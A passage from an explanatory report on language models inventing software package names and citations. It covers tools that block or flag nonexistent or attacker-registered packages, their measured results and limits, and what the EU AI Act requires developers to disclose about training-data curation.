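The developer could then confirm the cause by counting the same identifiers before and after that step.

Other error patterns are weak evidence about filtering. A model will fail on papers newer than its training data however that data was filtered, and errors that appear only after post-training arise after filtering. When models from several companies invent the same name, filtering may or may not be the cause.

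### Blocking names that do not exist

A developer whose model fails the test may not have time to retrain it. For package names, one alternative is to check each name while the model is writing it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, describe a program that does this for Python:

1. It waits until the model writes "pip install" in a block of code.
2. It compares the characters that follow with a list of 706,618 names from PyPI.
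3. It gives zero probability to any token that could not lead to a name on the list.
4. It lets the model end the name only when the name is complete.

The researchers tested five small models from 2023 and 2024 on prompts designed to provoke invented packages. They also tried adding information about real packages to the prompt and asking the model to check its own answer:

| Model | Invented share of packages | With package information | With self-checking | With PackMonitor | Extra time for PackMonitor |
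|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 0% | 13% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 0% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 0% | 8% |

PackMonitor scores zero by design, because the model cannot finish a name that is not on the list, but this does not show that the package is the right one. For example, a model might start writing google-protobuf, which does not exist, when the right package is protobuf. After "google-", PackMonitor could lead it to a real but unrelated package. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. Scores on the HumanEval programming test did not change, but its tasks rarely call for installation commands.

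PackMonitor also does not cover requirements files or coding agents that install software themselves. It needs control over the model's token probabilities, so it is mainly a tool for developers and people who run open models.

The same method could force a model to write only registered DOIs, but a registered DOI can still belong to the wrong paper. Naser built a classifier that checks citations using only their text. Given one invented citation and one real one, it identifies the invented one about 83% of the time for models it was not trained on. It could help decide which citations to look up first, but it cannot replace the lookup.

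### Names that attackers have registered

Once an attacker registers an invented name, the registry lists it as a real package. An existence check will then accept it, and PackMonitor will allow it as soon as its list includes the name.

Hillah and colleagues therefore built a detector that also reads a package's registry record. It looks for packages less than 180 days old that have only one release, no named author or almost no description. In their test of 1,734 code samples, these checks added ten warnings to the 225 from the existence check. All ten concerned two packages that the prompts had named, and the researchers do not claim that either is malicious. The test shows that such a detector can flag packages that pass an existence check, but it does not establish how often its warnings are right.

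Raj and Sahu's tool flagged 179 package names in code from two Llama models, 90 of which were already on PyPI. They describe these 90 as squats or low-quality lookalikes, but many may be false alarms. Of the 90 warnings, 54 were for pil, faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage, which are also the correct import names for well-known packages, except that PIL should be capitalized. The tool checks whether a name is a valid import name only when PyPI has no package of that name, so it can flag correct code.

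Their classifier relied mostly on whether a package had listed maintainers and a link to GitHub. A simple rule that flagged only packages lacking both worked about as well. New legitimate packages often lack this information, and an attacker could easily supply it. Raj and Sahu also passed 85 failed prompts to a larger model from the same family, but it produced clean code for only 14.

A stricter option is to let the model install only packages from a reviewed list. A list that predates the model's release would block names that attackers register later, but it would exclude legitimate new packages and could still contain older malicious ones.

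### What developers must disclose in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they prepare training data, but most of this information stays private. Annex XI of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lists "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)" among the required details. Companies that build on a model must also receive information about curation, according to the European Commission's *Annex 12* page. According to Crowell's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, the documentation goes to these companies, national authorities and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models.

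A voluntary code of practice includes a form for this documentation. The copy in Dastra's *Model Documentation Form* calls for a general description of data processing, such as filtering out advertisements, with a recommended length of 300 words. It does not call for details of how much text each step removed or what happened to identifiers.

Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains. If a developer used only part of a large public dataset, it must describe its general approach to selecting that part. But the section on data processing is limited to copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, and expressly excludes data selection meant to make a model more capable. The section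 on synthetic data excludes the use of AI models to clean or enrich text. A developer could therefore complete the template without explaining its quality classifier or how it rewrote its training text.

The duty to publish a summary took effect on August 2, 2025, and the AI Office's enforcement powers began a year later. Models on the market before the duty took effect have until August 2, 2027. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries by January 12, 2026, before enforcement began, and none of them was from a major developer.

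The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The main changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) are later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions, wider permission to use personal data when testing for bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. None of these requires developers to report how often their models invent identifiers. Developers could use the public template's optional comment fields to report their release-test results and the share of identifiers that survived each cleaning step.
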